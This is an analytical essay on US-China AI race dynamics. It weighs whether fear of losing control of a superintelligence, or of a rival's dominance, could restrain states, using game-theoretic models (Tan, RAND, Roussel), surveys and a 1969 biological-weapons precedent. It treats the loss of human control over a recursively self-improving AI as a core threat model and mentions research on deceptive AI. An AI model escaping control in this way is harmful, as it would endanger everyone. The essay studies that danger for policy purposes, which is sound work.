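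A close race is the hardest case for the argument that fear of dominance is enough. Delaney points out that there is no finishing line that guarantees victory to the first state to cross it. The outcome depends on the size of the gap, and China is unlikely to lose its power if its AI remains nearly as good as America's. If both countries start a recursion in the same month and expect to stay level, neither has much to fear from the other's dominance. But the danger of losing control is at least as great as before, because two projects could now go wrong.

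Hendrycks and Khoja would deny that the countries could expect to stay level, since they think a recursion could make even a small lead decisive. If they are right, even close competitors should be alarmed when a rival starts one. Their argument seems sound for a very fast recursion. In a slower one, the trailing country might keep up by stealing or copying the leader's work, which would weaken its motive for sabotage just as both countries were handing their research over to machines.

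Giving China the latest American models would reduce its fear of American dominance, but one more government could then lose control of them. Sharing safety research is a better way to reduce that danger, but it does little to reassure a country that is falling behind.

Promises of restraint offer a rival limited reassurance. Hendrycks and Khoja say that Russia would take no comfort from an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes. Delaney considers the possibility that America wouldn't bother to subdue China even if it could, because doing so would divert resources from its own rapid growth and sacrifice the gains from trade. The attempt might also put American cities at risk if some Chinese missiles had survived. This could well be true, but it would be strange for Beijing to stake its survival on it.

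Fear of dominance has the large advantage of outlasting the alignment problem. A superintelligence that reliably obeys its owner is a better tool for conquest than one that might turn on everybody. If an American company convinced everyone that it had solved alignment, China would have more reason to sabotage the company's data centres. But the company would lose its own reason to stop, because it would no longer fear losing control. Deterrence would then depend entirely on the threat of sabotage, and that threat would have to be much more effective than it needed to be when the company was also afraid.

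### Wang's warning in November 2026

Alexandr Wang, who co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, has since become Meta's chief AI officer. On 22 November 2026 he posted an essay on X announcing that superintelligence was "arriving". According to Lichtenberg's *‘Superintelligence is arriving’* (2026), he was responding to a claim by Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, to have proved the Riemann Hypothesis with the company's AI model Claude. Other mathematicians had not yet checked the proof. Wang reasoned that AI research is much less intellectually demanding than the Riemann Hypothesis, so AI would soon be able to automate it (ETV Bharat, *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang*, 2026).

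In the passages that appear in TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*, Wang finds it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement", which repeats what he and his co-authors wrote about recursion in 2025. He adds that it is "equally hard" to imagine keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than people in every field. His worry therefore covers the finished system as well as the way of building it. This matters for the original dilemma because, if nobody could control such a system, its builder could not use it to dominate anyone. The builder and its rivals would share the remaining danger, and the shared-fear argument starts from that danger.

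Wang doesn't draw this conclusion. The passages in TheWrap are about humanity and the AI industry and mention neither rival states nor sabotage, so they aren't evidence that he has changed his mind about MAIM. A less powerful superintelligence might also remain controllable yet be powerful enough to defeat a rival.

The essay relies more on the builders' own judgement than the 2025 paper did. Wang calls it "lazy" to assume that superintelligence is inevitable and that the only problem is how to make it safe. He wants the whole industry to leave its "default path". In a follow-up post, which ETV Bharat quotes, he said that leadership mattered more than ever and pointed to Meta's decision to delay its Muse model for months. He also cited Meta chief executive Mark Zuckerberg's call for all AI companies to devote most of their computing power to serving people rather than to recursive self-improvement.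 This does not formally contradict the 2025 paper, which was sceptical about voluntary restraint between great powers and said less about restraint by companies. Still, appealing to the leaders of AI companies would have little point if only the threat of sabotage could move them.

Wang acknowledged that the heads of other AI companies had already said much of this. His essay is therefore weak evidence of a new consensus and no evidence of what governments believe. But it alarmed people on both sides of American politics. Lichtenberg reports that Jon Favreau, Barack Obama's former chief speechwriter, wanted elected officials to do everything they could to stop the companies, while the conservative broadcaster Megyn Kelly asked how many more warnings it would take. Meta still expected capital investments of $135 billion to $145 billion that year, largely in AI infrastructure.

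## The case that states will race despite both fears

Some writers think the United States and China would race to build superintelligence even if each feared both losing control of it and being dominated by the other. They reason that only the winner would benefit, while losing control would be a catastrophe for everyone. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes a blunt version of this argument, "Winner takes all, and there is no pause button," in order to dispute it.

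### A shared danger and a private prize

David Tan, the finance professor who wrote the January 2026 Lowy Institute article about the "suicide region", observes that nobody in a normal market would build a product with a 50% chance of exploding. But a state that declines to build AI is still in danger, because a rival's AI could destroy the world. Tan therefore expects states to treat the danger as a "cost of doing business".

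The article draws on a model from Tan's (2025) *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. In the model, two states compete to deploy an AGI that would give its owner a decisive advantage, so it is close to what others call superintelligence. The first state to deploy it gains that advantage if the system is aligned, but both states suffer equally if it isn't.

Suppose deploying reduces a state's payoff by 8, the system has an 80% chance of being aligned, and a catastrophe would reduce each state's payoff by 100. The expected harm from catastrophe is then 20 for each state, whoever deploys. If the prize is worth 20, the state that deploys first can expect 0.8 × 20 − 20 − 8 = −12. That is an expected loss, but a state that lets its rival go first can expect a larger one, −20. A state would rather go first than second if the prize is worth more than 10, but deploying is worthwhile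 in itself only if the prize is worth more than 35. The suicide region lies between 10 and 35.

If the catastrophe were ten times as bad, the prize would have to be worth more than 260 to justify deployment, but each state would still prefer to go first for any prize over 10. A state would suffer the extra harm whether or not it went first, so the harm doesn't affect its choice. Tan calls this the "cancellation effect". The worse catastrophe makes the suicide region much wider without making states race any harder. They deploy at the same point as before, but more of their deployments are bad bets.

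Fear can even speed up the race if each state thinks it is the more careful one. In the original example, suppose a state thinks its own system has an 80% chance of being aligned and its rival's only 75%. Going first avoids an expected harm of 5, so the state will now deploy for a prize of 3.75. If the harm from a catastrophe were 1,000, it would deploy even without a prize. Tan calls this extra motive the "saviour premium" and sees it in AI company leaders who say they must build the technology before someone less careful does. For the same reason, he doubts that a "warning shot", a disaster short of extinction, would slow the race unless it led governments to change the rewards.

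The shared-fear argument has a serious problem. Two governments could be equally terrified of losing control and race because of that fear, each convinced that the other would be more reckless. A government that thought its rival was more careful would have a reason to let it win, but it is hard to imagine Washington or Beijing thinking that of the other.

### What if the rival might wait?

The cancellation effect depends on the assumption that if one state doesn't deploy AGI, the other will. Tan compares deploying first with deploying second and leaves out the possibility that neither state deploys. He contrasts the AGI race with nuclear deterrence, where a state that doesn't strike can expect to survive, so a more destructive war makes striking first less attractive. But his formula for a nuclear first strike is the same as his formula for whether deploying AGI is worthwhile in itself when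 the winner takes everything. If each state could count on the other to wait, his AGI race would work like nuclear deterrence, and neither would deploy for a prize worth less than 35.

Even a small chance that the rival will wait makes the size of the catastrophe matter again. If that chance is one in ten, the smallest prize for which a state would deploy rises from 10 to 12.5. If the catastrophe is also ten times as bad, that minimum rises to 35.

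Tan's defence is that he is modelling a race already under way, in which the opponent's acceleration is "the default rather than a strategic choice to be deterred". This may well be true of the last few weeks before deployment. But deterrence is meant to change what the opponent does, so a model that treats that behaviour as fixed can't show that deterrence fails.

The model also doesn't include sabotage. Sabotage hurts the state that tries to deploy much more than the one that waits, so its harm doesn't cancel out when a state compares the two options. If the threat of sabotage added 20 to the expected loss from deploying, a state would again need a prize worth more than 35. Tan's argument is therefore much stronger against relying on shared fear alone than against MAIM, though MAIM still has to make the attempt worse for a state than stopping.

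Tan's own remedies also change the rewards. One is to make developers deposit a large sum, which they forfeit if they deploy without independent safety certification. To remove the suicide region completely, the sum would have to be twice each state's loss from the catastrophe, which he admits is impossible if the catastrophe is global ruin. Another is to share the prize with the loser, who would have to receive about 42% of it in the original example. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) builds on Tan's model with a voluntary scheme that would use part of the gains from the race to speed up safety research.

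### The RAND prisoner's dilemma

In their 2025 RAND report, Abraham and colleagues use a simpler game that leaves more room for cooperation. Two countries simultaneously make a single choice between developing AGI at a baseline pace and accelerating by neglecting risk mitigation. Exactly one of them will succeed. Cooperation therefore means that both countries race more carefully, and neither gives up AGI.

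The country that succeeds receives A, and the other receives a smaller benefit, B. If both choose the same pace, they have equal chances. If only one accelerates, the careful country's chance of winning falls to x, which is less than half. If either accelerates, both suffer a harm, c, when AGI arrives. This harm covers loss of control, misuse and war between great powers. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if (0.5 − x)(A − B) > c, that is, if what a country gains by accelerating against a careful rival exceeds the shared harm.

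For example, if A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.25, a country gains 0.25 × 8 = 2 by accelerating, before counting the shared cost.

| Outcome for the country | Shared cost of 1 | Shared cost of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither accelerates | 6 | 6 |
| It accelerates alone | 7 | 5 |
| Both accelerate | 5 | 3 |
| Only its rival accelerates | 3 | 1 |

When the shared cost is 1, each country does better by accelerating, regardless of what the other does. When it is 3, each does best by copying the other, which makes this a trust game. Cooperation becomes stable once the cost exceeds 2, but mutual acceleration remains stable too.

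No cost is large enough to make a country hold back if it expects its rival to accelerate. If the cost were 1,000, accelerating against such a rival would be worth −994 and holding back −996. This is because one accelerating country already brings the whole cost, so a second adds no danger. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the game would change if two accelerating countries were more dangerous than one. In this example, a country would hold back against an accelerating rival if its own acceleration added more than 2 to the shared cost.

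They also assume that both countries have the same information and the same view of the risks and benefits, which is a strong assumption about Washington and Beijing. Governments act on the cost they perceive, so the two could still cooperate if both thought it was 3 when it was really 1.

A second version of the game adds timelines. Each country chooses a pace and keeps to it over many rounds. AGI might arrive in any round, and until it does the countries earn returns from ordinary AI. Cooperation is easier if AGI seems far off and careful development brings higher returns in the meantime. Suppose the shared cost is 1 and, when its rival is careful, a country earns 0.5 more per round by being careful too than by accelerating. Cooperation is then stable as long as the chance of AGI arriving in any round is below one in three. This suggests two countries could cooperate for years and then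 start racing as AGI came close. If accelerating brings higher returns in the meantime, as it may for companies competing for customers, even the early cooperation is in doubt.

Countries can also adjust their pace in response to each other, for instance by agreeing that if one accelerates, the other will accelerate permanently. This works only if each can detect what the other is doing. Tan expects inspections to calm the race while both sides are far from AGI, but to set off a sprint near the end, when the trailing country can see it is about to lose.

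### Buying safety with a lead

The best-known policy version of this view is more hopeful. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on alignment at OpenAI, argued for it in 2024 in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his essay *Situational Awareness*. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's technological advantage over Iraq in 1991, when the coalition lost 292 people and Iraq lost tens of thousands. He concludes that democracies must get there first. A large lead would also let them slow down when it mattered, perhaps for six months in the middle of an intelligence recursion, while a country only two months ahead would have no time to spare. He calls slowing down in this way "cashing in" part of the lead.

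He finds the idea of a safety treaty "fanciful" because a government that takes superintelligence seriously enough to worry about safety will also realise that falling a few months behind could mean staying behind forever. If he is right, officials who learn to fear losing control will learn to fear a rival's dominance at the same time, and the second fear will push them to race.

Aguirre (2025) argues in *Keep the Future Human* that AGI would "absorb and seek power rather than grant it". A government that believed this would not expect to gain power by racing. But it would have to be firmly convinced, since even a modest chance of controlling the system might look like a chance of supremacy.

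Aschenbrenner's plan relies on fear of losing control too, because a leader without that fear would have no reason to use its lead to work on safety. Its rivals would also have to let it build that lead without sabotaging it, and they might try to overtake it when it slowed down. Roussel and colleagues' model includes a case in which the frontrunner pauses while the laggard races.

In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach finds that Aschenbrenner's forecasts about computing and energy have held up better than his political ones. Aschenbrenner expected governments to tighten security around AI, but commercial deals and looser export controls run counter to that forecast. Dubach also thinks research on deceptive AI weakens the case for Aschenbrenner's optimism about safety. Aschenbrenner later founded an AI investment fund that, according to Aalborg University, manages more than $1.5 billion.

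It is unclear whether America has much of a lead to give up. In 2026 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, reported that Chinese laboratories had largely closed the performance gap with the best Western models (Habertürk's *Çin açık kaynak yapay zekada ABD’yi geride bırakıyor!* quotes the passage). The Commission's annual report for the same year still found a significant gap in computing power, according to UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI*. More computing power might produce a lead later, but America can't give up any of that lead now.

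### The call for a Manhattan Project

In November 2024 the same Commission had urged Congress, as its top recommendation, to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. One of the commissioners, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI.

In *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, Lovely found no evidence for Helberg's claim in the Commission's 793-page report, which mentioned AGI only where it recommended racing to build it. China's 2017 AI plan does call for China to lead the world by 2030. But its target was an industry worth 1 trillion yuan, which Lovely thinks looks more like ordinary industrial ambition than a bid for superintelligence. He doesn't claim to know that China isn't racing.

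A year later the Commission's first priority was a new agency to run export controls and sanctions. The Tribune's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress* mentions a "Quantum First" goal for 2030 but no AGI project. One recommendation on AI and other advanced technologies was classified, so the Commission may not have dropped the idea. Coverage of the 2026 report is mostly about China's access to Nvidia's chips.

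The lack of evidence matters because the case for racing is much weaker if the rival isn't racing. Making that case may also push the rival to race. *Against Aschenbrenner* argues that the talk of national survival in *Situational Awareness* makes the dangerous world it describes more likely. The RAND trust game shows how this could happen, since each country accelerates if it expects the other to. An American Manhattan Project would give China good reason to expect the United States to accelerate.

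### When the argument holds

A state that is sure its rival will race has reason to hold back only if it thinks that catastrophe would be worse than subordination and that its own racing would make catastrophe appreciably more likely. According to the Lowy Institute article, states regard certain defeat and the loss of sovereignty as worse than a high probability of catastrophe. An extinct nation has no sovereignty either, so extinction can't be the lesser loss. The preference makes more sense as one for a gamble over certain defeat, in which case a leader's attitude to risk matters a great deal.

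Losing the race may not mean complete defeat, however. *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence* gives the example of North Korea, which resists coercion even though the combined economies of the United States and South Korea are a thousand times larger than its own. A state that expected its nuclear weapons to protect it even if it lost would have less reason to gamble on winning.

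Whether a state's own racing adds to the danger depends partly on what its rival would do with more time. If Aschenbrenner is right that a two-year lead allows for caution and a two-month lead doesn't, a close pursuer makes the leader more dangerous. The pursuer would then make both countries safer by dropping back, provided the leader used the extra time to be careful.

Suppose a rival racing alone has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. A second state could join the race and would have an even chance of winning if catastrophe is avoided. Winning is worth 1 to it and losing is worth 0. If joining raises the danger to 16%, the state should race unless it thinks catastrophe would be more than 42 times as bad as winning would be good. If joining raises the danger to 30%, it should hold back if it thinks catastrophe would be more than about 2.3 times as bad. If joining adds no danger, it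 should race however bad the catastrophe would be.

The argument for racing is therefore strongest near the end of a race with several competitors, when one state's withdrawal would change little, and weaker years earlier, when a state's restraint might still influence its rivals. Katzke and Futerman share Tan's assumption of a decisive advantage but favour cooperation, mainly because they think a rival might reciprocate a state's restraint.

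A state that can sabotage its rival's project doesn't have to choose between racing and surrendering, even if it is certain that the rival will race. Without that ability, it faces the choice Tan describes.

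## How much fear would make a state hold back

Roussel and colleagues base their case for self-restraint on a model of how much fear would make a state pause. They published it in May 2026 without peer review. The model contains no threats of sabotage, so it deals with what fear alone could achieve.

### How the model works

Two states want superintelligence, and each decides once whether to race or pause. A state that wins and keeps control of its system gets a payoff of 1, and the loser gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. The loser therefore does as well as the winner when W is 0 and gets nothing when W is 1. If the winner loses control of its system, both states get −C, where C is the harm from uncontrolled AI.

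When W is 1, total defeat is worth 0, so a government with C = 2 thinks that losing control would be twice as far below total defeat as victory would be above it. An older model by Armstrong and colleagues could not represent such a government. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) explains that the older model fixed the value of a disaster at 0 for everyone, so even sworn enemies would think a disaster no worse than losing.

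A state that pauses runs no risk of losing control. A state that races has a 15% chance of losing control if it wins. Roussel and colleagues write a state's expected utility, the average of its possible results weighted by their chances, as

EU = P(win) × [s₁ − (1 − s₁)C] + P(lose) × [s₂(1 − W) − (1 − s₂)C]

P(win) and P(lose) are the state's chances of winning and losing. Its own safety level is s₁ and its rival's is s₂. A state that pauses has a safety level of 1, and a state that races has a level of 0.85. The bracket after P(win) is what winning is worth on average, given the chance of losing control. The bracket after P(lose) is what losing is worth, which depends on how careful the rival was.

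If both states make the same choice, the better-placed state, or frontrunner, wins with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). Δ is the capability gap, which combines things like computing power, research progress and GDP, and σ is technological uncertainty. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in the formula one of the states always builds it, so σ works more like the amount of luck in the race.

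A state that races against a pausing rival multiplies its odds of winning by e^B, where B = 0.15/σ. If σ is 0.1, even odds become about 4.5 to 1, which is an 82% chance of winning. The pausing state still has an 18% chance, because a pause in this model is closer to careful development than to a moratorium. If both states pause, one of them still wins, and does so safely.

### Deriving the thresholds

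Suppose the rival pauses. By racing, a state raises its chance of winning from P to a higher value, P_R, and each extra victory is worth W. But whenever it wins by racing, it runs a 15% risk of catastrophe, which would cost it the prize of 1 as well as C. It does at least as well to pause if

0.15 × P_R × (1 + C) ≥ W × (P_R − P)

Solving for C gives the cooperation threshold, the level of fear at which a state will pause as long as its rival does:

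C ≥ (W/0.15) × (1 − P) × (1 − e^(−B)) − 1

Now suppose the rival races. If the state pauses, its chance of winning falls from P to P_S. In the cases where only racing would bring it victory, the winner will have cut corners whatever the state does. The 15% risk is there anyway, and racing gains the state 0.85 × W on average. In the cases where it would have won even while pausing, racing just adds a needless risk. The state does at least as well to pause if

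0.15 × P_S × (1 + C) ≥ 0.85 × W × (P − P_S)

This gives the unilateral threshold, the level of fear at which a state will pause even if its rival races:

C ≥ (0.85W/0.15) × (1 − P) × (e^B − 1) − 1

The result matches the final formula in Roussel and colleagues' appendix. An intermediate line in that appendix contains an error, the factor s − 1 − sW, which is negative for every value of W. If that line were correct, a state with no fear would pause while its rival raced.

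### Two equal rivals

If the two states are equally capable, with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, the cooperation threshold is about 1.6 and the unilateral threshold is about 8.9. The table shows a state's expected utility in this case at three levels of fear.

| Outcome for the state | C = 1 | C = 3 | C = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither state races | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| It races alone | 0.57 | 0.33 | −0.53 |
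| Both states race | 0.28 | −0.03 | −1.08 |
| Only its rival races | 0.06 | −0.19 | −1.04 |

When C is 1, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and Roussel and colleagues call this world Preemption. When C is 3, it is a trust game, and they call the world Trust. When C is 10, pausing is better whatever the rival does, and they call the world Safe Harmony.

*The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, states that a moratorium becomes stable because the expected payoff of racing turns negative. In its model, however, that payoff only has to fall below the payoff of mutual restraint. At C = 3, a state that races alone can still expect 0.33, but it holds back because mutual restraint is worth 0.50.

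The two thresholds are far apart because a state's restraint achieves much less once its rival is racing. A state that races while its rival pauses raises the chance of catastrophe from zero to 12.3%, but one that joins a rival already racing raises it only from 12.3% to 15%. A government has to be very frightened to give up most of its chance of winning just to reduce that risk by 2.7 percentage points. In the RAND game of Abraham and colleagues, a second racer adds no danger, so no amount of fear would make a state hold back once its rival is racing.

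*Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) isolates the effect of a second racer with a two-player game. Starting a recursion is worth 1 to the player who starts it and does the same expected harm to both players. If that harm is 1.5 and the harms from two recursions add up, neither player should start one, whatever the other does. If two recursions are no more dangerous than one, the same numbers produce a trust game, in which each player does better to hold back only if the other does. Conitzer thinks the truth is probably between these two cases.

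Roussel and colleagues assume that the race stops when somebody wins, so harms from different racers hardly add up in their model. They acknowledge that a loser might carry on and build its own superintelligence. Suppose it did, and each state that raced added an independent 15% risk. In the example with equal rivals, the unilateral threshold would then fall from 8.9 to about 1.6, and the cooperation threshold to about 1.3. The trust game would almost vanish, and moderately frightened states would pause without having to trust each other. This assumes, perhaps too pessimistically, that the winner's safe superintelligence couldn't protect anyone from the loser's.

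In a trust game, we can't tell from the model which of the two stable outcomes to expect. Conitzer compares the situation to two neighbours who both like candles and share a house that may be extremely flammable. If one neighbour lights candles, the other might as well light some too, since the house will burn down anyway if it is flammable. But it would be odd for either of them to start. Conitzer's best explanation is habit. They may have got used to burning small candles, and kept lighting candles when only large ones were available. AI developers have likewise got used to racing with less dangerous systems, and each expects the others to continue.

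### A smaller prize or a luckier race

Both thresholds fall if the prize is smaller or if luck matters more.

| Assumptions, for equal rivals | Cooperation threshold | Unilateral threshold |
|---|---|---|
| W = 1, σ = 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| W = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| W = 1, σ = 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |

At W = 0.7, the loser of a safe race gets 30% of what the winner gets. Racing improves a state's chance of winning as much as before, but the state gains less by winning rather than losing, so less fear is enough to make it hold back. Anything that makes defeat more bearable, such as nuclear weapons that would survive a rival's breakthrough, would have this effect.

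When σ rises to 0.2, cutting corners helps less, and a state that pauses while its rival races wins 32% of the time instead of 18%. This affects the unilateral threshold most. A state that pauses alone gives up less of its chance of winning, and it prevents more of the danger because it is more likely to win.

The model leaves out sabotage, but this result suggests what effect it might have. Between equal rivals, σ matters only through the speed gained by racing. If sabotage halved B without changing the 15% risk, the thresholds would again be about 0.8 and 2.2. Sabotage could therefore be useful without destroying a project, if it wasted the time the builder had saved by cutting corners. This ignores the danger that sabotage might start a war.

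### When one state is ahead

Roussel and colleagues' fourth world, Subversion, requires one state to be ahead of the other. The frontrunner pauses because it will probably win anyway and wants to win safely, while the laggard races because cutting corners is its best chance of catching up.

With W = 1, σ = 0.1 and a capability gap of 0.2, the frontrunner has an 88% chance of winning if both states make the same choice. The laggard can raise its own chance from 12% to 38% by racing while the frontrunner pauses, and it will do so unless its C is above about 3.6. The frontrunner will pause even against a racing laggard once its C is above about 1.35. So if C is 2 for both states, only the frontrunner holds back, even though they are equally afraid. Both race if C is below 1.35 for each, and both pause if it is above 3.6.

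The lead therefore raises the C needed for a mutual pause but removes the need for trust. Equal rivals could settle on a mutual pause with C just above 1.6, but only if they trusted each other. With this gap they would need C above 3.6, but the frontrunner would then pause whatever the laggard did, and the laggard would do best to follow. On these assumptions, the trust game disappears once the frontrunner's chance of winning passes about 79%.

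Subversion is a problem for those who want the leading state to set an example, because the leader's caution gives the laggard an opportunity if the laggard is willing to gamble. In the usual picture of MAIM, a trailing state threatens to sabotage the leader, but here a frightened leader would want to be able to stop a reckless pursuer.

### What the model leaves out

In this game, the states choose only once, and superintelligence arrives or goes wrong in a single step. Roussel and colleagues expect that in a longer game, a state might pause until extra safety was worth less than getting ahead of its rival.

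In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study a game that runs through time, with two companies instead of two states. Each company can change its speed at any moment, while safety research advances at a steady rate. If the leading system gets ahead of safety research, a disaster that would permanently end both companies' profits becomes possible. Fudenberg and Koh mostly study equilibria in which each company responds to the current state of play. When the danger is low, racing is the only such equilibrium. When it is high, restraint is an equilibrium and racing is not. In between, both are equilibria. Roussel and colleagues find the same three ranges for equal rivals, so the pattern doesn't depend on the game having a single round.

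In the restrained equilibrium, a company that is behind races to catch up while the leader eventually stops and waits. This looks like Subversion, but it can end well because both companies can slow down once they are level. Restraint is harder to sustain if companies can hide new capabilities until release, since one that cheats can build a larger lead before anyone responds. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China. But no company in their game wins permanently, and a government that expects a decisive advantage to be permanent has less reason to let its rival catch up.

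Roussel and colleagues also give each state only two choices, although a state could continue at a more careful pace. They expect this middle course to be rational only under very specific circumstances. They also expect a moratorium to be harder with more than two competitors. They give both states the same C and treat it as a fact about the world, although they acknowledge that governments act on beliefs, which may differ.

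Their assumptions about pausing probably matter more. In *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a mutual pause means nobody builds superintelligence, so nobody gets the prize. With a 15% risk, mutual restraint is stable in that model only if catastrophe is more than about 5.7 times as bad as winning is good, compared with 1.6 times here. A government that wanted superintelligence would therefore need to fear catastrophe much more to accept a real moratorium than to accept careful development.

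Fear of losing control restrains a state only if it believes that pausing would make it safer, and pausing might carry some risk too. If a state that paused and won still had a 5% chance of losing control, and racing was as fast and as risky as before, the thresholds for equal rivals would rise to about 2.7 and 13.8.

### Where the 15% comes from

The 15% figure is a judgement based on surveys. Roussel and colleagues cite a survey of more than 2,700 researchers, in which 38% to 51% gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance. In an earlier survey, the estimated chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome was 31%. Neither survey covered the extra risk of racing compared with pausing, which is the input the model requires.

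Newer estimates are similar and no more precise. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports on a survey that AI Impacts published in September 2026, in which the median researcher put the chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 10%, and the mean was about 18%. Only about one in ten invited researchers replied, and AI Impacts thinks the sample contains too few people from the leading AI companies. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, one of those companies, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026).

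Other figures are hard to compare. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes an MIT panel that rated 18 of 24 risks more than 10% likely to cause catastrophe by 2030. But a catastrophe could mean $100 billion in losses, which is very different from losing control of a superintelligence. An earlier forecasting tournament put the chance of extinction from AI this century near 3%.

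The 15% risk also determines how much faster a racing state goes, so changing it moves the two thresholds in opposite directions. At 10%, the cooperation threshold for equal rivals rises from 1.6 to 2.2, while the unilateral threshold falls from 8.9 to 6.7. At 30%, the cooperation threshold is about 0.6 and the unilateral threshold about 21. When racing is more dangerous, a state is more willing to pause alongside its rival but much less willing to pause alone, because a rival willing to take a 30% risk would almost certainly win. If racing became more dangerous without becoming faster, both thresholds would fall. Roussel and colleagues give no evidence that risk and speed rise together in the proportion they assume, so the thresholds are best read as illustrations.

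### Is the fear growing?

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments may be closer to these thresholds than people assume, because the perceived cost of losing control is rising. Most of their evidence is from 2023 and 2024. It includes the open letter calling for a six-month pause, with more than 30,000 signatures, and the Center for AI Safety's statement on the risk of extinction. They also cite a 2023 YouGov poll in which 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI might cause human extinction. A single poll can't show that concern is rising, and these sources reflect the views of researchers, executives and the public, who don't decide whether a state races.

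Later surveys make a rise more plausible. The median estimate in the AI Impacts series rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in December 2024. In another survey, more than half of the researchers wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI (Sandle, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, 2026). Among Americans, 73% were concerned about AI threatening human survival, though they worried much more about people using AI to harm others (Quinnipiac University Poll, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). About eight in ten Americans think it is very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly under half think the same of competing with China (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026).

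But the AI Impacts figures measure how likely people think a catastrophe is, while C, a separate quantity in the model, measures how bad they think it would be. A government could come to believe that losing control was twice as likely without changing its view of how bad that would be compared with defeat.

The evidence about governments is more mixed. Roussel and colleagues cite President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety, the Bletchley Declaration that 28 countries signed that year, and the safety institutes that followed. They don't mention that President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. VOA reported that in November 2026 Trump called superintelligence "almost completely good" but added that "we have to watch it". The Chinese state news agency Xinhua reported that Xi Jinping told Trump the two countries should ensure that AI stays under human control (quoted in Rediff's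 *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)). The American account of the meeting was about keeping humans involved in military decisions, which a government might want even if it didn't fear a runaway superintelligence.

Roussel and colleagues concede that states have probably not crossed the threshold. They infer from current investment and competitive rhetoric that the major powers still expect racing to bring more benefit than harm. But their model doesn't support this inference. Between equal rivals with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, mutual racing is stable at any C up to 8.9. Two governments could therefore be well past the cooperation threshold and still race because neither expected the other to stop.

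## The 1969 US renunciation of biological weapons as a test case

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons because their consequences were "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable". This is probably the nearest thing to evidence that a great power will abandon a weapon it doubts it can control. The evidence is imperfect because Nixon had several other reasons, and the Soviet Union, which had just as much cause to worry about epidemics, went on to build the largest biological weapons programme in history.

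### From the dead sheep to the review

In March 1968 about 6,000 sheep died near Dugway Proving Ground, an Army test site in Utah, shortly after an aircraft had sprayed the nerve agent VX there. VX is a chemical weapon, but officials and the public at the time treated chemical and biological weapons together, as "CBW", so the deaths damaged the reputation of both. Jonathan Tucker's 2002 article *A Farewell to Germs* emphasises the television reports that followed in early 1969. The use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam brought more criticism.

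Melvin Laird, Nixon's defence secretary, asked for a review on 30 April 1969 because he expected the criticism to grow, according to declassified documents in *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler, 2001). On 28 May Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, ordered the review in National Security Study Memorandum 59 (NSSM 59). It covered the foreign threat, the usefulness of the weapons, and whether to ratify the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans their use in war. Nixon later said in his written statement, printed in the Public Papers of the Presidents, that no such review had taken place in over 15 years. The Pentagon was slow to contribute, and Kissinger had to extend the deadline to October, according to the summaries in the U.S. State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*.

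### What Nixon's advisers thought

In October the National Security Council staff summarised the findings, describing biological agents as cheap and highly toxic but "relatively uncontrollable", because an attacker could not be confident of confining the effects, even in a large target area. The effects were also hard to predict. Lethal germs were useful only for killing populations, and in an all-out war nuclear weapons would probably already have done that. Retaliating with germs would take too long, since a government would first have to notice the attack and then wait for its own agents to infect the enemy. The staff concluded that lethal germs had no clearly defined military use.

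The President's science advisers agreed, and had recommended that summer that the United States renounce offensive biological warfare and destroy its stocks. Lee DuBridge, the chief science adviser, repeated this at the National Security Council meeting of 18 November (minutes in Mauroni 2014, *U.S. Chemical and Biological Warfare Policy*). He thought an agent might take two weeks to incubate and retaliation another two. "We don't know how it spreads and we are unsure about possible epidemics," he said. Nixon gave the public a similar reason a week later.

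Outside the government, the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson was making a similar case to Kissinger, his former colleague. Meselson sent Kissinger studies that, according to Wampler, showed the weapons to be high-risk and of limited use. The Meselson Archive's *Nixon Decisions 1969-1970* lists some of these studies among unpublished articles written for Kissinger.

Laird wanted to keep chemical weapons. He told the meeting that chemical weapons were a deterrent but biological weapons were not, and that people who opposed biological weapons tended to go on to oppose chemical ones. He therefore wanted the government to stop using the term "CBW", which grouped chemical and biological warfare together. The day before, he had told Kissinger that biological research was defensible but that nobody could support biological warfare.

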